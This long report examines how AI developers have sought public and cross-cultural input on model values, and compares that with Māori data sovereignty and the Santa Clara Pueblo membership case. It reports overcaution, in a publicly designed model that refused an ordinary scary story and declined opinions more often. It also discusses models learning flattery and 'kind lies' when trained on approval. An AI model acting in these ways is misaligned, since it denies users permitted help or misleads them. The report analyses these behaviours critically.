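The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, which Anthropic's didn't specifically mention. These differences are a good argument for asking the public, since hundreds of people may notice something that a few experts missed.

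The two models scored almost the same on language understanding (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). American raters found them about equally helpful. The paper reports a slight advantage for the standard model on harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. The public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions of a test for social stereotypes, including disability, nationality and religion.

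However, the public model matched the survey answers of every American political group slightly less well than the standard model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. Both models gave answers closer to those of liberals than of conservatives. The participants may have wanted a model that declines more often, since many of them had asked for an impartial AI. A person can reasonably prefer a model with no political opinions to one that shares her own.

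Other changes are harder to attribute to the public's wishes. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the standard model wrote one and the public model refused. One of the public principles was to choose the response that is "least scary". Whoever proposed it may have been thinking of threats or disturbing replies, and probably few voters meant to rule out scary stories. They voted on short statements without seeing how a model would apply them.

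Some of the principles also conflict. One favours conversation "without filter", while another prohibits showing users how to harm themselves. Nobody voted on which should take priority, and the researchers left such trade-offs to the model. They also didn't directly measure how well it followed its constitution.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

Asking people to judge complete answers avoids some of these problems. OpenAI did this to get public input on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. A third lived in the United States, and others in countries including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. Participants had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language.

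OpenAI chose prompts on subjects where people might disagree about the best response. Each participant ranked four responses to between 5 and 20 of these prompts and gave reasons. A model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

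An average of 80% could hide large differences between countries. For example, the average could be 80% if Americans agreed 90% of the time and everyone else 75%. The ranking model had also learned from data on human preferences, which may have led it to agree with people even where the Model Spec was vague. OpenAI released the responses, so other researchers can look for differences between countries.

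OpenAI's researchers, partly with the help of another model, turned the disagreements into proposed changes. The company reviewed these internally, adopted some, postponed others, and set some aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. There is a sensible case for a review, since someone who ranks four answers to one political question isn't considering what might happen if a model produced tailored political messages for millions of people. But OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant, or let them vote on which ones to adopt.

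The company also focused on preferences that participants shared. It acknowledged that their disagreements can reveal "cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone", and left those disagreements for later research. Both exercises therefore did the least to address the conflicts that are central to fairness between cultures.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view, according to Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026). An average would give each culture some influence over disputed questions, which a search for shared preferences does not, but someone would have to choose the weights.

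### Who wrote Claude's current constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) replaced the earlier list of short instructions with a long explanation of the character and judgement Anthropic wants Claude to have. Amanda Askell wrote most of it, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts. Other Anthropic employees, outside reviewers and several Claude models also contributed.

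In Claude's constitution, good values don't mean a fixed set of "correct" ones. The main passage on different traditions, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, says Claude should act in a way that "many humans across ethical traditions" would recognise as sensible, open-minded and culturally savvy. The constitution puts more emphasis on whether Claude behaves ethically in particular situations than on its moral theories. This resembles Taylor's hope that people can agree on conduct without agreeing on the reasons for it.

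It is easier to be recognised as sensible than to be agreed with. A Catholic may consider a colleague thoughtful and fair-minded but still think she is wrong about abortion. This makes the standard realistic for a model that talks to people of every religion, but rather weak as a protection for minorities, because many people across several traditions could approve of an answer that nearly everyone in one small tradition rejects. Some communities also admire firm loyalty to inherited teaching more than open-mindedness, and they may see open-mindedness about that teaching as a fault.

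Anthropic has also consulted people outside the company. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, in *بحثاً عن ضمير للآلة* (2026), reports that more than 15 religious and cultural traditions have contributed to Claude's moral formation. An anthropologist warned in the Fortune article that turning to religion in this way can favour some traditions and distort others. A single rabbi or imam can't represent all the disagreements within a religion. According to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company also asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. Far more people took part than in the 2023 vote, but they described their hopes for AI rather than choosing rules for it.

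In all three cases, the company had more control over the result than the people it consulted.

| | American vote, 2023 | OpenAI survey, 2025 | Claude's constitution, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 1,002 American adults | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Anthropic's authors, with outside reviewers |
| Who set the questions | The researchers wrote the first 21 statements, and participants added others | OpenAI chose the prompts | The authors |
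| How principles were selected | Support in both opinion groups | OpenAI's internal review | The authors' judgement |
| Who made the final decision | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | OpenAI | Anthropic |

### Whether a fair process makes principles fair

Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue in *A Matter of Principle?* that AI should follow principles that come from fair processes. They reject two popular alternatives: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless.

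Their first objection is that neither gives enough guidance when several parties are involved. Suppose a religious charity uses a model to run an advice service, and a woman asks it about a marriage her parents have arranged. The charity, the woman and her parents may intend different things. "Harmless" doesn't settle the matter either, because people who disagree about arranged marriage also disagree about what would harm her.

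Their second objection concerns justification. If the parents ask why the model told their daughter to refuse, the company could reply that it considers this advice harmless, but this gives the parents no reason to accept the advice because they don't share the company's idea of harm. A fair process might give them one, because they could see that it had taken their views seriously and had not favoured anyone arbitrarily. Gabriel's (2025) summary of the argument adds that principles chosen this way could vary with context. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) takes a similar view, allowing for local customs and expecting people to actively endorse the principles.

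The American vote meets part of this standard. Every participant could propose statements and vote on the same terms, and people whose ideas failed can examine the data and criticise the rule. Anthropic also published a list of its own judgement calls, so critics can challenge specific decisions.

Claude has users around the world, and a vote among Americans can't justify Claude's answers to an Indian user, however fairly it was run. OpenAI's survey reached more countries, but its participants had less control over the questions. Claude's constitution draws on the widest range of traditions, but people from those traditions were not given a vote on it.

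People who disagree about values may also disagree about which process is fair. One practical response is to repeat the selection under other reasonable rules, such as three opinion groups instead of two or a different cut-off, and check whether the results change. A principle that passes every time has a better claim to public support than one that passes only under the rule its organisers happened to choose. Researchers could run this check on the American experiment because its votes are published.

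A better process might also collect people's reasons. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) proposes software that derives principles from people's reasons for preferring a response and from the values they want AI to have. This could have revealed what people meant by "scary". But the software would make many of the wording decisions that Huang and colleagues made by hand, and participants might find those decisions even harder to challenge.

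### Legitimacy where people reasonably disagree

Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue that crowdsourcing, human ratings and constitutional AI provide neither of two kinds of reason someone might have to accept a model's moral judgment that she thinks is wrong. One is evidence that the source is usually right, as when a patient trusts a doctor's diagnosis. The other is a belief that the decision came from a legitimate authority, as when a citizen pays a tax that she voted against.

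The 2023 model is a useful test of this argument because it combined all three methods. The public supplied the principles, ratings from other people had taught the model to be helpful, and constitutional training applied the principles. The argument is strongest where the voters disagreed, as they did over liberty and the common good. On that conflict, none of the methods gave a user any reason to accept the model's answer, because the public's statements had cancelled out, the participants hadn't chosen the raters, and no principle covered the conflict.

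The concern about assimilation is weaker for the principles that passed. If large majorities in both groups want a model to accommodate people with disabilities, that is a good reason to train it to do so for Americans. But two people can both vote for the "most fair and impartial" response and still disagree about which response that is. In training, the grader model picks it. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) acknowledges that no document can anticipate every value that might emerge across millions of conversations.

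Elections settle moral disputes without proving that the winners are right, and most losers accept the result. But voters in a democracy can remove the government at the next election or challenge a law in court. The participants in these exercises could only complain if a company ignored them, so Schuster and Kilov do not seem to be asking too much. Askell and colleagues expect to revise Claude's constitution as their understanding improves, but Anthropic decides when to do so and whose criticism to accept. This supports LaCroix's view that alignment is a question of governance.

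A company could partly meet the objection by promising in advance to adopt any principle that passes an agreed test, repeating the vote regularly, and letting people appeal against the way a model applies the result. This might work reasonably well within one country. It is harder across countries, because Americans and Indians don't share a political community whose majority has a recognised right to decide for everyone.

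OpenAI suggests future work could define several defaults for different value systems. A community could then follow principles its own members had chosen, even if most people elsewhere rejected them. But unless the community controlled the system, it would still depend on the company to keep offering that default.

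## Self-government by minorities: Māori language technology and the Santa Clara Pueblo case

A minority that runs its own institutions can decide some matters for itself, even if others disagree. It does not have to win a vote or persuade a company to keep offering the right default. Neither side concedes anything on the matters it controls, so fairness here doesn't mean equal concessions. Braithwaite's musicians did something similar when they divided the evenings instead of looking for music that both could stand.

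### Why a neutral state still favours the majority

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka made the best-known liberal case for such rights in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). He argued that a state can't stay out of culture. Many liberals had assumed it could, and that minorities needed no special rights as long as it did so and protected individuals. A state can do without an official church, but it has to run its schools and courts in some language, choose public holidays and draw internal borders. These choices usually suit the majority, so it doesn't need to ask for special rights. AI developers face much the same problem when they choose defaults.

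Kymlicka cares more about individual freedom than about cultures for their own sake. As the political philosopher Okin (1998) summarises his argument in *Feminism and Multiculturalism*, people choose how to live from options that their culture supplies and makes meaningful. Members of a small culture may lose these options, which the majority can take for granted. Special rights would therefore restore equality rather than give the minority an advantage.

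In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), the American philosopher Iris Marion Young objected to making assimilation a condition of equality. She argued that a group invited to join the mainstream on equal terms enters a game that has already begun, under rules that others wrote. The dominant group sees its own habits as normal and only other groups as having a culture. Young wanted oppressed groups to have a veto over policies that affect them directly, such as land use on Indian reservations. Her veto could protect a very small people because it depends on what a group has at stake, unlike the veto proposed for the Habermas Machine, which depends on the group's size.

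### Protection from outsiders and control over members

Self-government can protect a group from outsiders, but the group can also use it against its own members. Kymlicka called measures of the first kind external protections, such as a rule that stops outsiders from buying a tribe's land. He called measures of the second kind internal restrictions, such as a rule that punishes members for leaving the tribe's religion. He generally supported external protections and opposed internal restrictions, because a culture that forbids its members to question it no longer gives them the freedom that justified protecting it.

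Many measures both protect a group from outsiders and restrict its own members. The legal scholar Halley, in *Culture Constrains*, takes Kymlicka's example of land that a tribe holds in common. Common ownership stops richer outsiders from buying the land piece by piece, a process that devastated many tribes after the United States divided reservations into private plots. But members can't sell or mortgage land they don't individually own, so a poor member who wants to leave has no land to sell. Kymlicka treats this restriction as a side effect. Halley replies that it also helps to hold the community together, whether or not anyone intended it to. The distinction is still useful for asking whom a measure constrains, as long as we allow that it can constrain both outsiders and members.

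### How Te Hiku Media built Māori speech recognition

Te Hiku Media, a charity in the far north of New Zealand, is a fairly clear case of external protection. It belongs to five Māori iwi, or tribes, and has broadcast in te reo Māori, the Māori language, since the early 1990s. Its archive includes recordings of many native speakers from generations whose children often grew up speaking English. According to Mahelona's slides, *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (2022), the archive held 3,500 hours of audio from 2014 onwards, labelled by speaker and topic, as well as 600 digital video tapes and hundreds of cassettes.

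Few people could search this material because transcribing it by hand was slow and expensive. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes how Te Hiku set out to automate transcription with money from New Zealand's Ka Hao Fund and help from a local company, Dragonfly Data Science. Speech recognition software learns from recordings paired with exact transcripts, and almost no such pairs existed in Māori.

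Te Hiku first explained the project to elders and asked them to come to the station and read phrases aloud. This won their support but didn't produce enough speech, so Te Hiku opened the work to children, middle-aged people and learners of the language. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, producing a little over 300 hours of labelled speech (NVIDIA, which makes the chips Te Hiku uses, gives this account in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*). *Indigenous ASR* (Mahelona and Jones, 2020) reports that this was enough to train the first Māori speech recogniser, using the free software DeepSpeech. Te Hiku then used the recogniser to speed up transcription of the archive.

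*Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that the system transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy and speech that mixes Māori and English with 82%. *Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024) cites a *Time* report that the system outperformed similar attempts by large international companies. A small group can therefore build a better tool than a much richer one when speakers' trust is the scarce resource.

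### Why Te Hiku kept control of the recordings

A technology company could have offered Te Hiku money and engineers in exchange for the recordings. Te Hiku keeps them mainly because they contain much more than samples of pronunciation. In them, elders describe mountains and rivers, navigation by the stars, and which side of a tree to take bark from for medicine. Krug's *How a Māori Radio Station Became an AI Pioneer* recounts a talk in which Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, discussed this knowledge and its obvious interest to drug companies. Outsiders have often used Indigenous peoples' knowledge without consent, payment or credit.

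Te Hiku also objects to how large companies get their data. OpenAI trained its speech recogniser, Whisper, on audio from the web in many languages, including Māori. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* links to the organisation's critique, "OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation". On this view, a company that collects a language without asking its speakers and then offers it back to them as a product repeats a pattern of colonisation, even if the product works.

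A licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, is an alternative to an ordinary open licence, which lets anyone use the data, and to an ordinary sale, which transfers control to the buyer. Under the terms for Te Hiku Media's transcription service, whoever submits a recording remains its guardian, and Te Hiku Media lets them share it in line with the customs that apply to it. The speech that volunteers contributed may be used only for the benefit of Māori. RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) lists the conditions of a 2024 agreement on recordings for such tools. Nobody may profit from access to the recordings or reuse them in ways the parties haven't agreed, and a review will check how well the tools handle dialect.

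Te Hiku refused outside control but accepted outside help, including NVIDIA's hardware and free software. It runs its computers in its home town of Kaitaia. It has also extended its collecting to Hawaiian and Cook Islands Māori, and built an app that teaches Māori pronunciation. ITU, the UN's agency for digital technology, describes the app's aim as restoring the native sound of the language and avoiding assimilation to English.

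By 2026, other Māori projects were working on similar principles. Keegan, a university researcher, had built a model that speaks Māori and chosen not to release it publicly. He was discussing its guardianship with three tribes, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, none of which is among the five that own Te Hiku. Control of Māori data is thus spread among several tribes, with no single body deciding for all Māori.

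The licence places almost no restriction on Māori, who can still use Whisper or any other product. But it can't stop a company from collecting Māori speech that other people have put online. Someone also has to interpret "the benefit of Māori", since a Māori business that wants to sell an app may see that benefit differently from an elder who recorded a family history.

### The membership rule in Santa Clara

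The Santa Clara Pueblo case is much harder because the group used its authority to exclude some of its members' children. Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American tribe in New Mexico, has existed for over 600 years and had about 1,350 members in the 1970s. Under a 1939 rule, the tribe gave membership to the children of men who married outside the tribe, but not to the children of women who did.

Julia Martinez, a member of the Pueblo, married a Navajo man in 1941. Their children grew up on the reservation, spoke its language, Tewa, and took part in its life. The trial court found that her daughter Audrey and others like her were culturally Santa Claran "for all practical purposes". But the children couldn't vote in tribal elections or hold secular office. If their mother died, they would have no right to stay on the reservation or inherit her home. The family tried to persuade the tribe to change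 the rule, then sued under the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, which forbids tribes to deny anyone the equal protection of their laws.

The three courts that heard the case, *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez*, took different approaches.

| Court | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| District court (1975) | For the Pueblo | Its people can best decide which traditional values to keep, and they have to live with the decision |
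| Court of appeals (1976) | For the Martinez family | The rule was recent, discriminated by sex and did a poor job of identifying who was culturally Santa Claran |
| Supreme Court (1978) | For the Pueblo | Congress had not given federal courts the power to hear such a case |

The U.S. Supreme Court held, by seven votes to one, that the Indian Civil Rights Act did not allow the family to bring this suit in federal court, so it never decided whether the rule was discriminatory. Six of the seven also held that the tribe itself was immune from such suits. The Act let federal courts review only whether a tribe was lawfully detaining someone, and Congress had considered and rejected wider review. The justices expected people to bring other complaints to tribal institutions. They also warned that federal judges who ruled on such matters could damage a tribe's ability to remain a distinct people.

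This left Martinez with a right but almost nowhere to enforce it. Santa Clara's constitution gave judicial authority to the tribal council, which had also made the rule. After hearing a case, council members "retire to a private place" and decide by majority, according to Santa Clara Pueblo (2021). A complaint to the council might still have succeeded, but it would have been more like lobbying legislators than appealing to a separate court.

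### Okin's criticism of group rights

Okin argued that defenders of cultural group rights treat a group as if everyone in it had the same interests, and her criticism applies directly to a rule like this one. If culture matters because it supports self-respect and freedom of choice, as Kymlicka holds, then a person's place within the culture matters at least as much as the culture's survival. A girl may belong to a secure culture and still learn that she has a lower place in it than her brother, because he can pass on his membership and she can't.

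Kymlicka opposed open discrimination by sex, but Okin raised two objections to his position. First, most discrimination happens at home, in how families divide work and arrange marriages, where a test of public rules won't detect it. Virtually no culture would pass the test if it covered private life. Second, by 1995 Kymlicka had exempted indigenous peoples and other conquered nations from the requirement to be liberal internally. Okin found his reasons unconvincing but didn't pursue the point.

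There is a reasonable argument for the exemption. The United States took most of the land of the peoples it conquered and tried for generations to dissolve their governments, so it has a poor claim to correct them, even when they are wrong. But that argument is about who should change the rule, and Okin was mostly concerned with what happens to a woman while the rule remains in place.

Halley sees two problems with the rule besides sex discrimination. It bases membership on descent, which Kymlicka himself considered illiberal, rather than on participation in the culture. It also rewards women for marrying inside the tribe and punishes them for marrying outside it. Excluding the children of every mixed marriage would end the sex discrimination but still leave Audrey Martinez without a vote.

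### The defence of tribal authority

Some of the strongest defenders of the decision were Native American women. Francine Skenandore (2002), an Oneida lawyer, accepts that the rule raised a legitimate claim of discrimination. But she argues that an Indian woman's identity depends on her tribe's existence, so a tribe's power to define its own membership is also a women's issue. The feminist legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon had asked whether male supremacy was being passed off as tribal tradition. Skenandore objects that MacKinnon presented the case as if Martinez had to choose between being a woman and being Santa Claran.

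The Pueblo adopted a constitution in 1935 that the federal Bureau of Indian Affairs had developed. According to Skenandore, its first membership rule let the council accept children of any mixed marriage, whether the member was the mother or the father. The stricter rule challenged in the case came four years later. It may have expressed an older custom, as the district court believed, but the council was working within an American-designed system and may have written down something close to American ideas about fathers and families. If so, protecting the rule from outside interference would partly have protected the result of earlier assimilation.

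Under the rule, the children of Rina Swentzell, a Santa Claran scholar, weren't members because she had married a non-Indian, while her brother's children were. Still, she defended leaving the matter to the tribe at a conference held before the Pueblo changed the rule (published in Valencia-Weber, Swentzell and Petoskey, 2015, *40 Years of the Indian Civil Rights Act*). In her childhood, men dealt with outsiders but came to her great-grandmother's kitchen each morning to ask what they should do. Her great-grandmother was one of five senior women called *gia*, or mother, and the community used the same word to honour men who led well. An outsider who counted the men on the council would have missed much of the women's influence.

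The law professor Gloria Valencia-Weber pointed out that the Martinez family went on living at the Pueblo as part of the community after the decision. She also described the Onondaga Nation in New York, where membership follows the mother's line and the children of men who marry outside are excluded. A federal ban on unequal membership rules would have ended that system too, although women there choose the male leaders and can remove them.

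These are good reasons to doubt that outsiders understood the Pueblo, but they don't fully answer the complaint. The Martinez children could stay in their home because their neighbours were decent, but they would have been safer with a right to stay. Informal influence is insecure in the same way, since the council could ignore the advice of five respected women.

### How the Pueblo changed the rule

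Swentzell told the conference that the Pueblo would work the problem out in its own way. In 2012, members voted overwhelmingly to change the policy (*Santa Clara Pueblo votes to change membership rule* (2012)), and on 18 December 2014, the council repealed the 1939 rule (Santa Clara Pueblo, *Title IV* (2025)). A child born since then can join through either parent, with the council's approval.

People born earlier with only one member parent face a longer process, which the council last amended in November 2025. Santa Clara Pueblo's *Title IV* (2026) requires them to state in an application how well they speak Tewa, how much they have taken part in community life, and whether they have ever disobeyed the council. Adults whose applications succeed become conditional members for up to two years, without a vote or a share in the tribe's distributions. The council then interviews them and makes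 a final decision. It need not give reasons for the first decision, no court can review either decision, and a conditional member rejected in the final decision can never reapply. If the old rule also excluded someone's grandmother, the family may have to apply for her membership first, even if she has died.

The reform supports the defenders of tribal authority in one important way, because the Pueblo ended the discrimination without a federal court order and nobody can dismiss the new rule as imposed by outsiders. But the old rule lasted 75 years, 36 of them after the Supreme Court's decision. Waiting for internal reform is harder to recommend to people who need a home or a vote in the meantime. A child born on 17 December 2014 still faces a harder process than one born a day later.

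### Who speaks for a culture

Swentzell and Valencia-Weber shared a panel and agreed about the decision, but they described the Pueblo's opinion differently. Swentzell recalled that everybody in the community was happy with the decision. Valencia-Weber said that a core of people who called themselves progressives had always wanted equal treatment for women. Both could be right if the progressives disliked the rule but disliked federal interference more. In that case, their objection to the rule would not have shown up in a survey with only the question "Do you support the decision?"

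Okin (1999) argues in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* that where men have more power, they are usually also the ones able to define the group's interests. She proposes separate discussions with the women of any group whose spokesmen claim special rights, especially the young women, because older women have often built their lives and standing around the existing customs. In *Susan Okin Responds*, she adds that young women also disagree with one another, as they did over headscarves in French schools. Separate discussions are a sensible precaution, but if a government organises them, the minority may reasonably suspect that the government will listen to the women it agrees with.

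Membership rules make the problem worse because they determine who can vote to change them. Suppose 100 adults have grown up on a reservation, and 60 want to repeal a membership rule that excludes 30 of those 60. Only 30 of the 70 voters, or 43%, then favour repeal, so the rule survives even though most of the people who live under it oppose it.

The political theorist Anne Phillips thinks much of the difficulty comes from the idea of a culture as a single thing with clear borders and an agreed content. In *Multiculturalism without Culture* (2007), she still supports policies that reduce inequality between majority and minority groups, without assuming that a person's background explains what they believe. She also rejects the view that standards of equality hold only relative to a culture. In *A conversation with Anne Phillips* (Phillips, Byrne and colleagues), she opposes people who misuse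 the language of women's rights to attack minorities. On her approach, it would be inaccurate to describe Santa Clara as either "patriarchal" or "egalitarian", because its members held both views.

This objection applies strongly to systems in which one simulated agent represents a whole country's culture. It applies less to the Pueblo or Te Hiku's five tribes, which are political bodies as well as cultures. The Supreme Court upheld the Pueblo's authority because the Pueblo was a government older than the United States, and didn't have to find that its members agreed. A government can legitimately act for people who disagree, provided they have some way to change its decisions. Santa Clara's members eventually had a way to do this, but the people the Pueblo had excluded depended on others to use it for them.

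### The "Memetic Capture" proposal

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes extending this kind of authority to AI. The title refers to AI systems gradually taking over how a community creates, chooses and passes on its culture, until the culture no longer serves people and they can't tell. This is harder to notice than losing a job, because someone whose tastes have slowly changed experiences only the new tastes. Sahoo concludes that communities need to set rules before a system spreads rather than complain afterwards.

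Permanent assemblies, with members chosen partly by lot, would write binding mandates for AI systems that affect culture. Indigenous peoples, linguistic minorities and other marginalised groups would have guaranteed seats according to their "cultural stake" rather than their share of the vote. Communities could also refuse to let companies train on their cultural materials, or set conditions, much as Te Hiku does through its licence. The assemblies would handle three kinds of question differently:

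- **Rules for everyone** would need a supermajority.
- **Values that conflict between communities** would get separate mandates, each covering AI used mainly within one community. A community could also opt out of a general mandate that conflicts with its values.
- **Values that resist measurement** would go into written assessments by community members, and regulators would have to respond to them.

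Self-government is a more serious answer to value pluralism than a single vote, because it doesn't use one procedure to settle every conflict. Participants in the public exercises that Anthropic and OpenAI ran had no comparable power, since the companies made the final decisions.

The supermajority protects small groups less than it seems to. If a community has 10% of the seats and a rule needs two thirds, everyone else can pass it without them. The opt-out therefore provides most of the protection, but it raises the Santa Clara problem again. If an assembly required AI advisers to give sons and daughters equal advice about inheritance, a community could opt out against its daughters' wishes. Sahoo would let courts review mandates for compliance with fundamental rights, which is roughly the protection Julia Martinez sought and didn't get, but doesn't explain how a court should weigh that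 review against the community's right to opt out.

New kinds of cultural AI would also need approval before release. This may be the most important part of the plan, because it changes what happens when people fail to agree. At present, everyone is left with the existing models and their slant. Under Sahoo's rule, a new type of product would stay off the market, so its developer would have a strong reason to satisfy the assembly. People who wanted the product, including people in the minority, would also lose out.

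Sahoo also proposes an index of how diverse AI-produced culture is. It uses entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread over several categories:

diversity index = entropy of AI output / entropy of the human culture, up to a maximum of 1

This index can miss the loss it is meant to detect. Suppose 90% of a country's human-made culture is in English and 10% in Māori, while 90% of the AI output is in English and 10% in French. The two entropies are identical, so the index is a perfect 1, even though the AI output contains no Māori. Comparing each community's share separately would avoid this problem.

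The paper acknowledges several dangers. Asking for "the values of community X" can freeze an identity that its members are still arguing about, which is close to Phillips's objection. Organised interests inside a community could capture its assembly. A community might also freely choose more AI in its cultural life, and Sahoo accepts that the system would have to respect that choice. The argument also contains a tension, because if people can't recognise that AI has changed their values, members of an assembly may not either. Early action helps only with technologies that haven't already spread, and people have been using chatbots for years.

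### Small groups and other people's models

Te Hiku's tool turns speech into text, and 300 hours of labelled recordings were enough to get it started. A model that can advise a daughter about marriage needs far more text and computing power, and a people the size of Santa Clara couldn't train one from scratch. It could adapt a model someone else has released, but it would inherit that model's defaults, which further training doesn't reliably remove. For example, the Iraqi agent in the Peking University experiments was trained on Iraqi survey answers but still drifted towards the American position in debate.

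Separate mandates don't solve this, because few AI systems are used mainly within one community. A Māori teenager who asks a general chatbot for advice is using the same product as hundreds of millions of other people. A company might make a special version for a large minority, but it might find it cheaper to withdraw the service from a group of 1,350 people.

Even groups with their own models often depend on others to run them. Catalyst IT, a Wellington company, donated a year of computing power and website hosting to run Keegan's Māori voice model. The tribes that become the model's guardians will need another arrangement when the year ends.

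Withholding data also has a drawback. If the best Māori recordings stay with Māori organisations, large companies' products may handle the language worse, and the Māori who use those products will encounter more mistakes. But the organisations keep something to bargain with. Having their own working system also means they lose less if talks with a company fail. In the earlier bargaining example, losing less was enough to win the smaller culture a larger share.

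### Decisions that communities have to share

Dividing authority among communities works only where the decision itself can be divided. A public hospital can let each patient choose whether an AI system gives a diagnosis first to her or to her family. It can't so easily apply each community's own rule for who gets the last intensive care bed, because one community's rule would determine what happens to another community's patients.

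Families can also span two self-governing peoples. The Martinez children had a Santa Claran mother and a Navajo father, so each tribe could have had a claim on them. Santa Clara's current code requires full members to give up membership in any other tribe. If each tribe had its own AI adviser, a child with a parent in each would get two sets of advice, and neither tribe would have the authority to decide which she should follow.

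Radio frequencies also have to be shared, because two stations in the same place can't broadcast on the same one. Māori brought a claim against the government, arguing that their treaty with the British Crown gave them rights to the radio spectrum. According to Mahelona, money from the part of that claim about 4G mobile networks paid for Te Hiku's speech recognition research. Te Hiku could decide alone what to do with its recordings, but it could afford the research only because Māori had first settled a dispute with the rest of the country over a shared resource.

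## A proposal for a fixed minimum that no culture's values can override

Some communities that have to share one AI model hold values that others could never accept. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that developers shouldn't bargain over those values. They propose a "floor" of four standards that every model must meet everywhere, and allow cultural variation only above it. They wrote the paper for a workshop on pluralistic alignment, research that tries to make AI serve people with different values.

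### The four standards

Kazeev and Phan object to training AI on average preferences because values people sincerely hold can ruin the societies they live in. This is a harsher objection than the usual one, that people disagree. They also distrust ratings of individual answers, because people say they want accuracy but tend to reward answers that sound confident and agree with them.

Each standard in the floor therefore has a test that doesn't depend on anyone's approval.

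| Standard | What the model must do | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Solve the user's actual problem | Results, such as whether the business survives |
| Factual accuracy | Get the facts right | Forecasting scores and checks on its confidence |
| Honesty | Never mislead users about what its own estimates indicate | Whether its stated confidence holds when testers reword the question |
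| Lawfulness | Refuse to help with bribery, fabricated evidence or arbitrary power | Whether rules are predictable and apply to everyone alike |

Competence is the goal, and the other three limit how a model may pursue it. The model should give the most useful answer that is also accurate, honest and lawful, and refuse if there isn't one. This rules out kind lies, such as exaggerating how well a medicine works. The exaggeration might persuade a patient to take it, so a model judged only on results would learn to exaggerate. Kazeev and Phan compromise a little with commerce by allowing a model to write a persuasive sales pitch, as long as it doesn't invent a satisfied customer.

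Beyond the fixed minimum, they want models to adapt to local language, holidays and diet, and also to real disagreements, such as the one between individualism and collectivism. They call it incompetent to give career advice that assumes a collectivist user is an individualist. By that standard, the models in Jeripity Venkata's experiment gave Nigerian users incompetent advice.

### Evidence about majority values

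To show why a fixed minimum is necessary, Kazeev and Phan collect surveys in which large populations hold views that AI companies publicly reject. Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. About nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt told the World Values Survey that people often get jobs through *wasta*, or personal connections. But they were describing what happens, and many may have been complaining. Better evidence from the same survey is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable.

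UNICEF also reports behaviour and belief separately for hitting children. Roughly 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, but only about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary. Kazeev and Phan count well over two billion adults in countries where most people reject homosexuality, but that total seems to include people who disagree with the majority.

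The surveys still support the main claim, since a model that copied local majorities would sometimes endorse practices its own developer condemns. But they don't show that these four standards would prevent this. If a family asked for help finding their son a wife from their own caste, a model could help them accurately, honestly and, where such matches are legal, lawfully. Its help would also count as competent, because Kazeev and Phan define success by the user's goal. Yet they list caste segregation among the things that a fixed minimum should keep AI from endorsing.

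The same gap appears with hitting children, which is legal at home in over 130 jurisdictions. Requiring competence would rule it out if the parent's goal is a healthy child, but perhaps not if the goal is to quiet the child right away. A minimum that included human rights would cover both cases more directly.

### What the proposal asks people to do

Kazeev and Phan make four commitments, each for a different audience.

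- **Researchers** should train models on outcomes instead of approval, using proxies where they can't observe the outcome.
- **Alignment teams** should train for the floor first and adapt to cultures afterwards. They should check that local versions still meet the floor for each subgroup, and publish it in numbered versions that affected communities can challenge.
- **Policymakers** should support adaptation in language and conventions but resist pressure to extend it to values that break the floor.
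- **Everyone** should try to make AI a better version of humanity instead of a copy.

The second of these is the most practical. A developer could start tomorrow by testing whether its Arabic and English answers about vaccines agree.

### Whether the floor is itself cultural

Kazeev and Phan answer six objections in the paper. One is that users will choose a model that flatters them. They reply that AI companies already treat flattery as a defect, which is true but doesn't show that a franker company would keep its customers. Another is that only democratic agreement makes values legitimate, and they reply that majorities have often voted for discrimination. They read laws that call for "human-centred values" as requiring safety and rights, not agreement with public opinion. They also say their argument holds even if bad institutions aren't the only cause of social failure, as long as values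 help to keep the failure going.

Another objection is based on Coherent Extrapolated Volition, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Kazeev and Phan reply that nobody can yet work out what people would want in that case, whereas nearly any goal requires accurate information and predictable rules.

The remaining objection, and the most serious for fairness between cultures, is that accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness might just be the values of the European Enlightenment presented as neutral. As Neuman (2026) argues in *Justice After Identity*, a model that always appeals to rights, tolerance and equality may have good values, but calling it unbiased makes one historical morality the baseline for judging all the others.

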